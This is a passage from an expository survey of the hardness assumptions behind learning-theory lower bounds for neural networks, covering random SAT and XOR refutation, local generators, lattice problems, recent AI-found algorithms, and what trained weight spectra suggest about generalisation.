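The 2014 assumption covered random formulas with almost any kind of constraint, not only clauses. For each kind, Daniely and colleagues considered the smallest number of literals one can fix to make the constraint false whatever the others are. This number is $K$ for a clause with $K$ literals and 13 for a majority of 25 literals. They assumed that for every power $d$, random formulas with $n^d$ constraints are hard to refute if this number is large enough and the constraint passes one further test. In one version, the constraint passes if its literals can be assigned random truth values that always or nearly always satisfy it, while every pair of literals looks like two independent coin flips.

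Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, showed that looking random in pairs is not enough. For a majority of 25 literals, with 1 for true and −1 for false, suppose that all the literals are false with probability 1/26, and that otherwise exactly 13 of them, in random positions, are true. Their sum is then −25 or 1, with mean 0 and mean square 25, just like the sum of 25 independent signs, and every pair of literals looks independent. But the constraint holds 96% of the time. For majorities of $k$ literals, the same construction violates the constraint with probability only $1/(k+1)$. The assumption therefore implied that, for large $k$, no efficient algorithm can prove that every assignment violates noticeably more than a $1/(k+1)$ fraction of the constraints.

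Groups of four literals give the trick away. The fourth power of the sum averages 15,025 in the example, compared with 1,825 for independent signs. Allen and colleagues proved that if every four literals look independent, the majority fails at least 10% of the time, for every odd $k\ge25$. Their algorithm uses this as follows:

1. For every group of up to four positions in a constraint, prove that the product of the literals there averages nearly 0 under every assignment.
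2. Conclude that under every assignment, any four literals of a typical constraint look nearly independent.
3. Conclude that every assignment violates about 10% of the constraints.

Step 1 has to cover all $2^n$ assignments at once, which linear algebra makes possible. Each product of four literals has the form $\pm x_ix_jx_kx_l$. If we treat each pair $x_ix_j$ as a single variable, the sum of these products over all $m$ constraints becomes a quadratic form, given by a matrix $A$ with about $n^2$ rows. Its value is at most the squared length of the vector of pairs, which is about $n^2$, times the largest singular value of $A$. The survey *New Spectral Algorithms for Refuting Smoothed k-SAT* explains that for random signs this singular value is about $\sqrt{m/n^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. No assignment can therefore make the sum larger than about

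$$n^2\cdot\sqrt{m/n^2}=n\sqrt m,$$

which is much less than $m$ once $m$ is much larger than $n^2$. An algorithm can quickly estimate the singular value and so check the bound. For products of $t$ literals the same method needs about $n^{t/2}$ constraints, although odd $t$ takes a more complicated matrix.

About $n^2$ constraints are thus enough to refute random majority formulas for any $k$, while the assumption required the number needed to grow with $k$. Allen and colleagues also refuted the assumption for the other two kinds of constraint used in the 2014 paper. This removed the support for three results, about DNFs with any growing number of terms, single halfspaces with imperfect labels, and intersections of four halfspaces.

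Daniely later reproved the result for single halfspaces using XOR instead of majority, and Daniely and Vardi reproved the result for DNFs using local pseudorandom generators. For intersections of $k$ halfspaces, Daniely and Vardi proved a lower bound of order $n^{k/11}$ on the running time, assuming Applebaum and Lovett's conjecture about the XOR-MAJ predicate. For four halfspaces, this bound is less than the time needed to read one input, so it does not restore the 2014 result.

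### Why clauses and XORs resist the same attack

In a random pattern of $K$ signs whose product is 1, any $K-1$ of the signs are independent coin flips, and only the product of all $K$ distinguishes the pattern from $K$ independent flips. An XOR constraint can therefore hold every time while every smaller group of its literals looks random. The same is true of a clause, because any pattern with an odd number of true literals satisfies it. The algorithm has to examine all $K$ literals together, so it needs about $n^{K/2}$ constraints in both cases.

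This is still the best known threshold for efficient algorithms. Later work, which the survey on smoothed $k$-SAT describes, made the method more robust without lowering the threshold much. With about $n^{K/2}$ clauses, the newer algorithms can also refute formulas in which an adversary chooses the variables of each clause and only the negations are partly random.

Even considerable progress beyond this would not disprove RSAT. It fails only if, for some fixed $d$, there are efficient algorithms that refute random $K$-SAT formulas with $n^d$ clauses for every $K$. If an algorithm needed only $n^{K/4}$ or even $n^{\sqrt K}$ clauses, the proofs would have to use longer clauses, but their conclusions would still follow. Allen and colleagues call RSAT "quite plausible" and suggest that it may hold even with $K$ not much larger than $2d$.

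The random $K$-XOR assumption has a smaller margin of safety, because it requires hardness with $n^{c\sqrt K\log K}$ constraints. The table compares the exponents for $c=1$, using natural logarithms.

| $K$ | Exponent in the assumption | Exponent at which the best attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 921 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,816 | 500,000 |

An attack with $n^{K/4}$ constraints would be harmless for large $K$, but one with $n^{\sqrt K}$ constraints would refute the assumption. Daniely's stronger assumption, for formulas where $K$ grows like a power of $\log n$, requires the problem to be hard with $n^{cK}$ constraints for some constant $c$. An attack would break this assumption if it worked for such growing $K$ and its exponent grew more slowly than $K$.

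### What the lower bounds show

Three families of algorithms provably fail below the $n^{K/2}$ threshold. Many SAT solvers rely on resolution, which combines pairs of clauses, such as $a\vee b$ and $\bar a\vee c$ into $b\vee c$, until a contradiction appears. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz point out that all resolution refutations of random $K$-SAT formulas with $n^{K/2-\varepsilon}$ clauses are exponentially long.

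The sum-of-squares method is more powerful. It proves that a formula is unsatisfiable by deriving a contradiction from polynomial equations and the fact that squares are never negative. Finding a proof of degree $D$ takes time $n^{O(D)}$. The algorithm of Allen and colleagues is a case of this method with degree $2K$. Grant Schoenebeck proved that random $K$-SAT and $K$-XOR formulas with only $n^{K/2-\varepsilon}$ constraints require a degree that grows like a power of $n$, so this method can't improve the threshold by any power of $n$. *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP* (2017) proves such bounds for every kind of constraint. Vitaly Feldman, Will Perkins and Santosh Vempala proved similar lower bounds for statistical algorithms, which work with averages over random constraints.

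A serious weakness of all this evidence is that the lower bounds also apply to a task that Gaussian elimination does almost instantly, which is telling random XOR formulas from those that some assignment satisfies completely. Daniely therefore assumes hardness only for formulas with some violated constraints. The same issue arises for clauses. If a hidden assignment makes an odd number of literals true in every clause, elimination finds it, though resolution and sum-of-squares do not. Elimination fails if 1% of the clauses have two or four true literals instead, and an algorithm that refuted RSAT would have to handle these formulas as well. The main risk to the assumptions is therefore an algebraic method that tolerates errors better than elimination does.

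NP-hardness also provides evidence for RSAT. Johan Håstad proved that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can tell satisfiable $K$-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment satisfies at most slightly more than a fraction $1-2^{-K}$ of the clauses. Long random formulas are also of the second kind, so RSAT amounts to assuming that they are as hard as Håstad's carefully constructed ones.

Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that random 3-SAT formulas with about $n^{1.4}$ clauses have short refutations, but every known efficient algorithm needs about $n^{1.5}$ clauses to find one. Between these two clause counts, a lack of short refutations therefore cannot explain why random 3-SAT formulas seem hard to refute.

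### Attacks on local generators

Applebaum and Lovett considered two classes of attack on Goldreich's generator, which in 2021 included all the known ones, according to Daniely and Vardi.

Linear attacks search for a small group of seed bits whose exclusive-or (XOR) agrees with the output bit more than half the time. If the predicate has such a group of $t$ bits, the output is a noisy $t$-XOR formula, and about $n^{t/2}$ output bits are enough to distinguish it from random. For XOR-MAJ, every such group contains all the bits of the XOR part and at least one bit of the majority part.

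Algebraic attacks try to turn each output bit into an equation of low degree. The predicate that Applebaum and Lovett had to abandon, which combines an exclusive-or with an "and", shows how this works. Modulo 2, the output bit is

$$y=x_1+\dots+x_a+z_1z_2\cdots z_b .$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+z_1$ removes the last term, because $z_1(1+z_1)=0$ modulo 2 when $z_1$ is a bit. The remaining equation is quadratic, however large $a$ and $b$ are. There are only about $n^2/2$ products of two seed bits, so an attacker with somewhat more than $n^2$ output bits can treat each product as a separate unknown and use Gaussian elimination. If the output bits are replaced with random bits, the equations almost certainly contradict each other.

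For a majority of $b$ bits, no such shortcut has degree below $b/2$. For a generator with $n^2$ output bits, Applebaum and Lovett's conjecture requires at least 10 bits in the XOR part and more than 72 in the majority. The linear attack would then need about $n^{5.5}$ output bits and the algebraic one about $n^{37}$, far more than the generator produces. Predicates that are uncorrelated with all small XORs also resist statistical algorithms and a large class of methods based on semidefinite programming.

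The lower bound $n^{\beta k}$ for a constant number $k$ of neurons is the most fragile of Daniely and Vardi's theorems about networks. It requires the security of XOR-MAJ to grow in proportion to the size $a$ of its XOR part, so an attack that needed only $n^{\sqrt a}$ output bits would invalidate it.

Another reason to expect secure local generators to exist is Applebaum's 2013 proof that they follow from a weaker-looking assumption about one-way functions. The assumption is that, for predicates in which flipping one particular input bit always flips the output, no efficient algorithm can find a seed that produces a given output of $n^s$ bits.

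### Which assumptions imply which

An algorithm that refutes random $K$-SAT formulas would also break local generators. Take the earlier example with the predicate $a\oplus(b\wedge c)$, and suppose that the output bit for the hyperedge (4, 2, 3) is 1. The seed bits at these positions then can't form any of the four patterns on which the predicate is 0, which are 000, 001, 010 and 111. Pick one of these at random, say 010, and write down the clause that excludes it,

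$$x_4\vee\bar x_2\vee x_3 .$$

Doing this for every output bit produces a formula that the seed satisfies. If the output bits are random instead, each excluded pattern is equally likely to be any of the eight, and the result is a random 3-SAT formula. An algorithm that distinguishes satisfiable formulas from random ones therefore also distinguishes the generator's output from random bits.

The argument works for every predicate that is 1 on exactly half of its inputs. Other predicates are insecure anyway, because an attacker can count the 1s in the output. So the assumption that local generators exist implies RSAT, and therefore also the 2020 theorem about random networks. No proof of the converse is known, so RSAT is the safer of the two assumptions.

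Feige linked 3-SAT to noisy 3-XOR, and the same idea works for longer clauses. Suppose an efficient algorithm could recognise noisy $K$-XOR formulas with slightly more than $n^{(K-1)/2}$ constraints. Given a random $K$-SAT formula of that size, the algorithm of Allen and colleagues can certify that any $K-1$ literals look random under every assignment. An assignment that satisfies the formula must then make an odd number of literals true in almost every clause, so it nearly satisfies an XOR formula, which the supposed algorithm would recognise. So if random $K$-SAT is hard to refute up to about $n^{K/2}$ clauses, Daniely's $K$-XOR assumption holds too. RSAT does not assume hardness at such high densities, so it isn't enough for this argument.

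### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the best-known assumptions in complexity theory. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a faster algorithm, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post written two days after OpenAI's announcement, its running time for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses is

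$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\cdot2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean.

This saving is small compared with what refuting RSAT would take. Ignoring the hidden constant and using logarithms to base 2, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is 0.66 for $n=2^{100}$ and 0.13 for $n=2^{10{,}000}$. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. For large $n$, its running time exceeds $2^{n^{0.99}}$. RSAT, the random $K$-XOR assumption and the local generator assumptions rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the new algorithm does not contradict them. Daniely and Vardi mention that stronger theorems would follow if local generators were secure against some quasi-polynomial-time attacks. Such security also remains possible.

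OpenAI's new algorithm rules out local generators with fully exponential security. Each output bit depends on a constant number $k$ of seed bits, so at most $2^k$ clauses on those bits can express it, with no new variables. An attacker can then run the algorithm to check whether any seed produces a given string. If the seed has $n$ bits and the string has $2n$ random bits, such a seed exists with probability at most $2^{-n}$. The attack therefore works in time $2^{o(n)}$ even on generators that only double the length of their seed.

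Fully exponential security was never possible for the much longer outputs in the learning proofs. Suppose that a generator with $k=10$ produces $n^3$ output bits. An attacker can choose $v$ seed positions and keep only the output bits that depend on no others. About $n^3(v/n)^{10}$ of them remain, which is more than $v$ once $v$ slightly exceeds $n^{7/9}$. The attacker can then tell whether the output is random by trying all $2^v$ values of the chosen seed bits, which takes about $2^{n^{7/9}}$ time. The same attack works for random clauses. None of the learning theorems based on random formulas or local generators assumed more security than this.

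It is still reasonable to ask whether the fall of ETH should reduce confidence in other assumptions. In October 2026, an algorithm refuted the conjecture that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero, requires roughly quadratic time. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier on why people believed the conjecture, which was mainly because many had looked for a faster algorithm without success. Unfortunately, according to the draft, 3SUM had nothing like the Cook–Levin theorem, which ties the difficulty of SAT to that of every problem in NP.

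No such theorem supports RSAT either. The evidence for it includes lower bounds for several families of algorithms, but an AI system may find an algorithm outside all of them. RSAT does have the advantage that a slightly faster algorithm can't refute it, whereas the 3SUM conjecture ruled out any improvement in the exponent and ETH ruled out any subexponential algorithm. Refuting RSAT would require polynomial-time algorithms that work at one fixed density for all clause lengths.

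### Training bounds that lose their support

Some running-time bounds for proper learning do rely on ETH. A single ReLU neuron can be fitted to $N$ points in $d$ dimensions by trying each of the about $N^d$ ways a hyperplane can split the points. Each split determines the points on which the neuron is active, and finding the best weights is then a convex problem. Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier showed that, under ETH, this kind of exhaustive search is essentially optimal for training small ReLU networks. Surbhi Goel, Adam Klivans, Pasin Manurangsi and Daniel Reichman derived some of their lower bounds for training depth-2 networks from Gap-ETH. This stronger hypothesis concerns distinguishing satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses, and any algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes Gap-ETH.

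These bounds are no longer justified, but nobody has shown them to be wrong. Fortnow makes the same point about finding $k$ mutually connected nodes in a network of $n$ nodes. ETH implied that $n^{O(k)}$ is essentially the best possible running time, but refuting ETH doesn't by itself provide a faster method. Likewise, a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically speed up network training. The NP-hardness results for proper training, including Blum and Rivest's theorem about three neurons, don't depend on ETH, so they still stand.

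### Learning with rounding and lattice problems

Other hardness results assume that learning with rounding (LWR) or learning with errors (LWE) is hard. Rounding acts like a small error, as in the earlier example with modulus 16, where it moved the inner product from 7 to 8. Attackers can therefore use the same lattice algorithms against LWR as against LWE. For suitable parameters, these algorithms take far more than polynomial time.

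LWR is also vulnerable to an algebraic attack that Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge developed for LWE. If the modulus is $q$ and there are $p$ possible labels, each label leaves about $q/p$ possible values $v$ for the inner product $\langle w,x\rangle$. The product of the differences $\langle w,x\rangle-v$ over all these values is 0 modulo $q$, which gives an equation of degree $q/p$ in the entries of the secret $w$. With 100 entries and $q/p=4$, this equation has about 4.6 million terms. If $q$ is prime, an attacker with somewhat more than 4.6 million examples can treat the terms as separate unknowns and solve for them. In general, the attack takes time $n^{O(q/p)}$. A learner may ask for any polynomial number of examples, so LWR can only be hard for such learners if $q/p$ grows with $n$.

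Reductions from LWE support LWR only if the modulus is larger than every polynomial or the number of examples is limited. The version that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues use is therefore less well supported than LWE.

Several results from 2026 affect LWE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ for certain parameters. These exclude the case where the modulus is polynomial in $n$ and the errors are as large as a fixed positive power of $n$. The algorithm is far from polynomial time and does not contradict assumptions that LWE takes time $2^{n^c}$ for some $c<1$. But Vardi's theorem of November 2026 about functions of $\log N$ input bits assumes that no algorithm solves LWE in time $2^{o(n)}$, so it can use only parameters that Hu's algorithm does not cover.

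The refutation of ETH does not directly give a similar attack on ordinary LWE. Each LWE equation contains about $n$ products, and determining the secret takes at least $n$ equations, so a straightforward translation into a SAT formula needs about $n^2$ variables. An algorithm that is only slightly faster than exhaustive search on $n^2$ variables is useless against a secret with $n$ entries. Structured versions of LWE, which replace the random coefficients with multiplication of polynomials, allow a much shorter translation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Nigel Smart's prompting, derives a subexponential attack on these versions when the secret consists of bits and the errors are small. The attack builds on the method behind the new SAT algorithm and is not practical at any realistic size.

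*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes a finding that Anthropic shared with cryptographers in November 2026, a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice cryptosystems and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Qian's theorem assumes that quantum computers can't approximate short vectors in every lattice, including unstructured ones, so the new algorithm does not undermine it.

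AI systems have also broken cryptographic schemes without solving the problems they are based on. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find flaws in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme based on a structured form of LWR. Such a scheme should let a sender fix a message in advance and reveal it later, but the agents showed that the sender could open the commitment to any message. The flaw was in the scheme's design and does not make LWR easier to solve.

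### Learning algorithms as attacks

The proofs provide another way to test the assumptions, by trying to find an efficient distribution-free learner for DNFs or for small depth-2 networks. Such a learner would break RSAT.

The October 2026 algorithms for learning sums of ReLUs do not threaten the underlying assumptions, because none of the hardness theorems covers the combination of Gaussian inputs, positive output weights and no biases. The AI-generated results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's selection of OpenAI's manuscripts as of October 7, include one on random SAT, but it concerns the number of clauses at which random formulas stop being satisfiable, not how to refute them. None of the listed titles mentions refuting random formulas, noisy XOR, Goldreich's generator or LWE. OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH less than three weeks later, so such a list can go out of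 date quickly.

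## What the results say about training and generalisation in practice

If the assumptions in the previous section hold, the success of trained networks must depend on something that the hard examples lack. The theorems give little direct information about what that is, but they rule out some candidates. One puzzle about deep learning is why networks generalise to new data, and a separate one is why they can be trained in a reasonable time.

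### Enough examples, too little time

A predictor that fits its training data generalises if it also does well on new data. Learning is computationally hard when no algorithm can find a good predictor in a reasonable time.

In the hard problems, finding a network that fits the data is harder than ensuring that it generalises. For example, there are $2^{1{,}000}\approx e^{693}$ networks that encode a hidden assignment to 1,000 variables. A network that errs on more than 1% of inputs fits 70,000 random examples with probability at most $0.99^{70{,}000}\approx e^{-703}$, so the probability that at least one such network fits them all is at most about $e^{-10}$. Someone with unlimited time could therefore try all of the roughly $10^{301}$ assignments, keep one that fits the data and almost certainly predict at least 99% of inputs correctly.

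Fitting the data is also easy if the trained network is large enough. Livni and colleagues consider a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. If the weights into the hidden layers are random, the last hidden layer's outputs on the examples will usually be linearly independent. Some choice of output weights then reproduces every label, even if the labels are random, and finding those weights is a convex problem.

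A network can reach zero training error on a hard sample and still do no better than guessing on new inputs. An efficient training method that did noticeably better would contradict the hardness assumptions.

The generalisation puzzle is why networks large enough to memorise their training data still predict new data well in practice. The hardness theorems don't explain this, because they cover only cases where learning fails. They don't contradict it either, because none of them implies that learning from photographs should be hard. A low test error on photographs shows that this task was not hard for the method used.

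### What a larger network does and does not fix

Practitioners often train a network larger than the task seems to require, which Livni and colleagues call over-specification. In an experiment that shows the benefit, they passed random inputs with 150 coordinates through a random depth-2 network with 60 hidden ReLU neurons, then used stochastic gradient descent to train new networks on the resulting input-output pairs. The new networks had 60, 120, 240 or 480 hidden neurons, and the larger ones converged much faster.

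Livni and colleagues suggest that training may gradually take less computation as a network grows from a single neuron to as many neurons as there are examples. The loss of a single neuron with a non-convex activation can have exponentially many local minima. At the larger size, a perfect fit is easy to find, though they expect the network to overfit in any reasonable scenario.

Over-specification can't overcome the hardness theorems for improper learners, which hold even when the learner may return a network of any polynomial size. If training a network a thousand times larger than the target worked on the hard examples, it would be an efficient improper learner and would contradict the RSAT assumption. The experiment doesn't test this case, because its inputs did not depend on the target's weights. Learning random networks of constant depth is feasible under that condition.

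Extra neurons can therefore remove only the difficulty of fitting a small network, which is what Blum and Rivest's theorem is about.

### An argument from random networks

Random networks matter here because they test one proposed explanation of why training works. The argument has four steps:

1. Some property of real tasks makes learning feasible.
2. One candidate is that the weights of the target network are generic, like random ones.
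3. No property that most random networks share makes learning feasible on every input distribution.
4. An explanation must therefore use the inputs, their relation to the target, or a property of the weights that is rare among random networks.

Daniely and Vardi trace the second step to an intuition that real weights are "random-like", and their 2020 corollary supplies the third.

Gradient descent with averaged gradients provably fails on parities, so the tasks on which it succeeds must differ from parities in some way. Selection probably accounts for part of the difference, since people build on the tasks where training worked and abandon the others, but it doesn't explain what the successful tasks have in common.

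The third step depends on RSAT and on a particular architecture, with one hidden layer, positive output weights and a clipped sum, so a generic property might still be enough for other kinds of network. The step also concerns all input distributions at once, so generic weights and ordinary inputs might be enough together.

Livni and colleagues provide an example of a rare property that does work on every distribution of bit strings. They consider depth-2 sigmoid networks in which the absolute values of the weights into each neuron, plus its bias, add up to at most $L$. The label is the sign of the output, which must be at least 1 in absolute value. For constant $L$, an algorithm learns these networks in time polynomial in

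$$\frac1\varepsilon\,d^{\,4L\ln(11L^2+1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $L=3$ the exponent of $d$ is about 55. Random weights are nowhere near satisfying such a bound. With 10,000 inputs and Gaussian weights of variance 1/10,000, the absolute values add up to about 80, and $L=80$ gives an exponent above 3,500. If $L$ may grow in proportion to $d$, learning is hard again.

### Do trained weights look random?

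The second step needs evidence about weights, which can come from trained networks. Researchers usually compare these networks' weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have variance 1/4,096, nearly all the singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The weight matrices of a newly initialised network follow this law closely, so later deviations are a sign of learning.

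Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined the language models BERT, Pythia and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In all three models, the query matrices, which help determine which other words the model uses when it processes a word, have many singular values above the predicted range. The matrices that process the output of this attention step stay much closer to the law.

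Staats and colleagues checked that the outliers reflect the data by comparing the corresponding singular vectors with the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary. In one BERT matrix, outlying vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with one of these directions, whereas the best match for random vectors in the same 768 dimensions would be about 0.12. In Pythia, singular vectors with large singular values had already begun to align with the data after 1,000 training steps.

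This agrees with earlier work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), they concluded that weight matrices come to encode the correlations in the data. *SETOL* (2025) develops that work into a theory in which the singular values outside the random range carry much of the information that helps a network generalise.

The rest of the matrix also affects performance, so it isn't purely noise. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that deleting the outliers can make a model collapse, while deleting parts of the random-looking bulk still lowers scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 6 to 13 points. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a random part plus a simple signal, but only as a modelling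 device.

The individual entries of well-trained matrices don't look Gaussian either. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that they typically follow a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails. The 2020 theorem for independent weights requires tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's, so it doesn't cover this case, though the requirement may be an artefact of the proof.

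The best evidence for random-like weights comes from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023). They trained image classifiers with fixed spatial filters, so that the networks learned only how to combine the filters' outputs. They then measured the covariance of the neurons' weights in each layer and drew new Gaussian weights with the same covariance, after rotating each layer to match the one before. The resampled networks classified 85% of images correctly, or 89% with a retrained final layer, compared with 92% for the original, but the method fails for narrow networks.

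In these classifiers, the individual neurons are close to random draws, and most of what the networks learned is in the covariance of the weights. This covariance is approximately low-rank, so the weights lie mostly in a few directions. Guth and colleagues could find those directions fairly well from the layer's inputs, without using the labels. The weights are therefore random only after accounting for the inputs.

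A low-rank covariance for the target's weights would not be enough to make learning easy without some restriction on the inputs. Suppose the weights are Gaussian but lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space. An adversary can then put all the inputs in that subspace, and the 2020 theorem applies with $r$ in place of $n$. Learning stays hard as long as $r$ grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of $n$.

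Measurements of trained weights have two further limits. First, the theorems are about the target network, which generates the labels, and nobody can inspect the weights of whatever generates the labels of photographs. A trained network is the output of a learner, so an efficient algorithm has already found the function it computes. Second, the weights of the hard networks in the 2020 theorem have exactly the Gaussian distribution, so these networks would pass every test for randomness, and no measurement of the weights alone can show that a network is easy to learn on every input distribution.

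### Where labels and inputs come from

A random network is also a doubtful model of real labels. On inputs fixed in advance, a random network of constant depth is close to a low-degree polynomial. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, point out that in practice networks do far better than support vector machines, which fit a linear predictor to a fixed set of features. That advantage would be hard to explain if real labels were simple polynomials of the input.

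Deep random networks have the opposite problem, as their outputs are too sensitive to small changes in the input. In the earlier example with sign activations, changing one of 1,000 input signs changes about 41% of the signs in the sixth layer, whereas changing one pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows. Real labels seem to be more complicated than the outputs of shallow random networks and much more stable than those of deep ones.

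The other doubtful part of the model is the adversary that sees the weights and then picks the inputs. One way to restrict this adversary is to limit its computing power. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, note that the standard definition of PAC learning includes distributions from which no efficient process can draw even one example. They compare this definition with one in which the inputs must come from a polynomial-size circuit.

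The number of examples a learner needs can depend heavily on whether a small circuit generates the inputs. The first example from Blanc and colleagues uses a very large set $H$ of bit strings. Apart from rare exceptions, a small circuit can produce only the members of $H$ that it has stored. The labels are arbitrary on $H$ and 0 elsewhere. If the inputs are uniform on $H$, a learner needs exponentially many examples. If they come from a small circuit, the learner only has to memorise the labels of the members of $H$ that appear in the sample. Blanc and colleagues prove a similar separation for functions that small circuits can compute, assuming that one-way functions and explicit sets of this kind exist.

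If local pseudorandom generators exist, random networks remain hard to learn even when the inputs must be easy to sample. A small circuit that contains the secret seed and the weights can follow the steps of the earlier proofs to turn the generator's output into clauses and the clauses into hard inputs. The hardness results that use Gaussian inputs or ciphertexts also still hold, because both are easy to sample.

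The more important restriction is therefore on what information the source of the inputs has and how that information affects the inputs. Real inputs often depend on their labels. A photograph of a dog looks as it does because a dog was there, and a sentence depends on what its writer meant. But nothing in these processes selects inputs for being uninformative, and this kind of dependence usually leaves many clues to the label.

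### What an asymptotic bound means at a fixed size

A theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm exists describes what happens as the number of inputs $n$ grows without limit, but does not specify the $n$ at which the difficulty starts. A running time of $2^{n^{0.1}}$ eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is only about 16 steps for a million inputs and about a thousand for ten billion. No algorithm this fast is known for the hard problems in the proofs, but the theorems alone do not exclude one.

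Problems that are easy in theory can also be hard in practice. An algorithm that takes $n^{55}$ steps counts as efficient because its running time is polynomial, but it is too slow to use. Training can also fail on a problem of modest size that an exhaustive search solves easily. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz give an example in which each input is 128 random signs and the label is the product of five of them. A computer can quickly check all of the roughly 265 million ways to choose five positions out of 128, yet a depth-2 ReLU network of size 128 did not learn the rule at all.

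### Is worst-case hardness relevant?

Some researchers conclude that worst-case hardness has little to do with practice. Zhao objects that the hard inputs are unnatural, and Blanc and colleagues say the standard definition is arguably too strict. Even Daniely wrote in 2026 that the usual account is at odds with practice. In that account, learning efficiently computable functions takes only polynomially many examples but exponential time, so theorists restrict themselves to very simple functions. Daniely suggests studying functions that humans can compute efficiently instead, and argues that there are good reasons to think these are learnable.

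Furman and colleagues agree that the worst cases are unrealistic, but use them to reject some explanations of why training succeeds. An explanation must be incomplete if it applies equally to parities, which are hard to learn. Their tree tensor networks have no bad local minima, but this also holds when the target is a parity, so it cannot fully explain why training succeeds.

The test also shows what some popular simplified models leave out. Deep linear networks have no activations, so they can represent only linear functions, none of which is hard to learn. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i k(x,x_i)$ over the training examples $x_i$, where $k$ measures similarity. Evaluating this predictor takes about as much work as learning it, so it can't represent a function that is quick to compute but slow to learn. Real networks can represent such functions, and a model that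 leaves them out can't show why training avoids the difficulty.

These positions are compatible. The existence of hard instances is poor evidence that a given practical task is hard, but it counts strongly against any explanation of learning's success in practice that ignores the task. The 2020 corollary provides a similar but narrower test of explanations that assume only generic weights.

### Clues that training can follow

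Malach and Shalev-Shwartz propose a property, local correlation, that passes this test. In their experiment, they raised the probability that each input sign is 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. The same network then learned the product of five signs perfectly.

The reason is that the bias makes the label correlate with each relevant sign. Each sign now has mean 0.2. The average of the label times one relevant sign is the mean of the product of the other four, or $0.2^4=0.0016$. With unbiased signs it is exactly 0. Detecting a correlation of 0.0016 takes roughly 400,000 examples, but the correlation grows as more of the relevant signs are known. The average of the label times the product of two relevant signs is 0.008, rising to 0.04 for three and 0.2 for four.

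Their theorem concerns binary-tree circuits, in which every gate combines two bits. Under some further conditions on the inputs, gradient descent learns such a circuit layer by layer if every gate that affects the output is sufficiently correlated with the label. Without such correlations, gradient-based algorithms fail. The theorem covers parities of $\log n$ bits on most distributions with independent bits, because the correlations shrink only polynomially in $n$. For a product of 64 independent signs, each with mean 0.2, the correlation with a single sign is about $10^{-44}$, so the nonzero mean no longer helps in practice.

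For unbiased inputs, Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors describe a similar idea with staircases and leaps. Compare the functions

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3$$

on uniformly random signs. In the first, $x_1$ is correlated with the output by itself. Once a learner has found $x_1$, it can find $x_2$ through the term $x_1x_2$, and then $x_3$. In the second, no single variable or pair gives any clue. The leap is the largest number of new variables that the learner must find at once, which is one for the first function and three for the second. With 1,000 inputs, there are at most 1,000 candidates for one new variable but about 166 million for a group of three. According to Furman and colleagues, this work connects the leap to how training moves from one saddle point of the loss to the next. The results apply only to particular families of targets.

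### Hierarchies in the data

While staircases build a function up from a few variables, hierarchical models assume that the data itself consists of nested parts, as a sentence consists of phrases and words. In a random hierarchy model, the label is a symbol that a rule replaces with $s$ new symbols. Further rules replace each of those with $s$ symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $m$ possible rules, one of which is chosen at random each time. The learner sees only the label and the final row of $s^L$ symbols.

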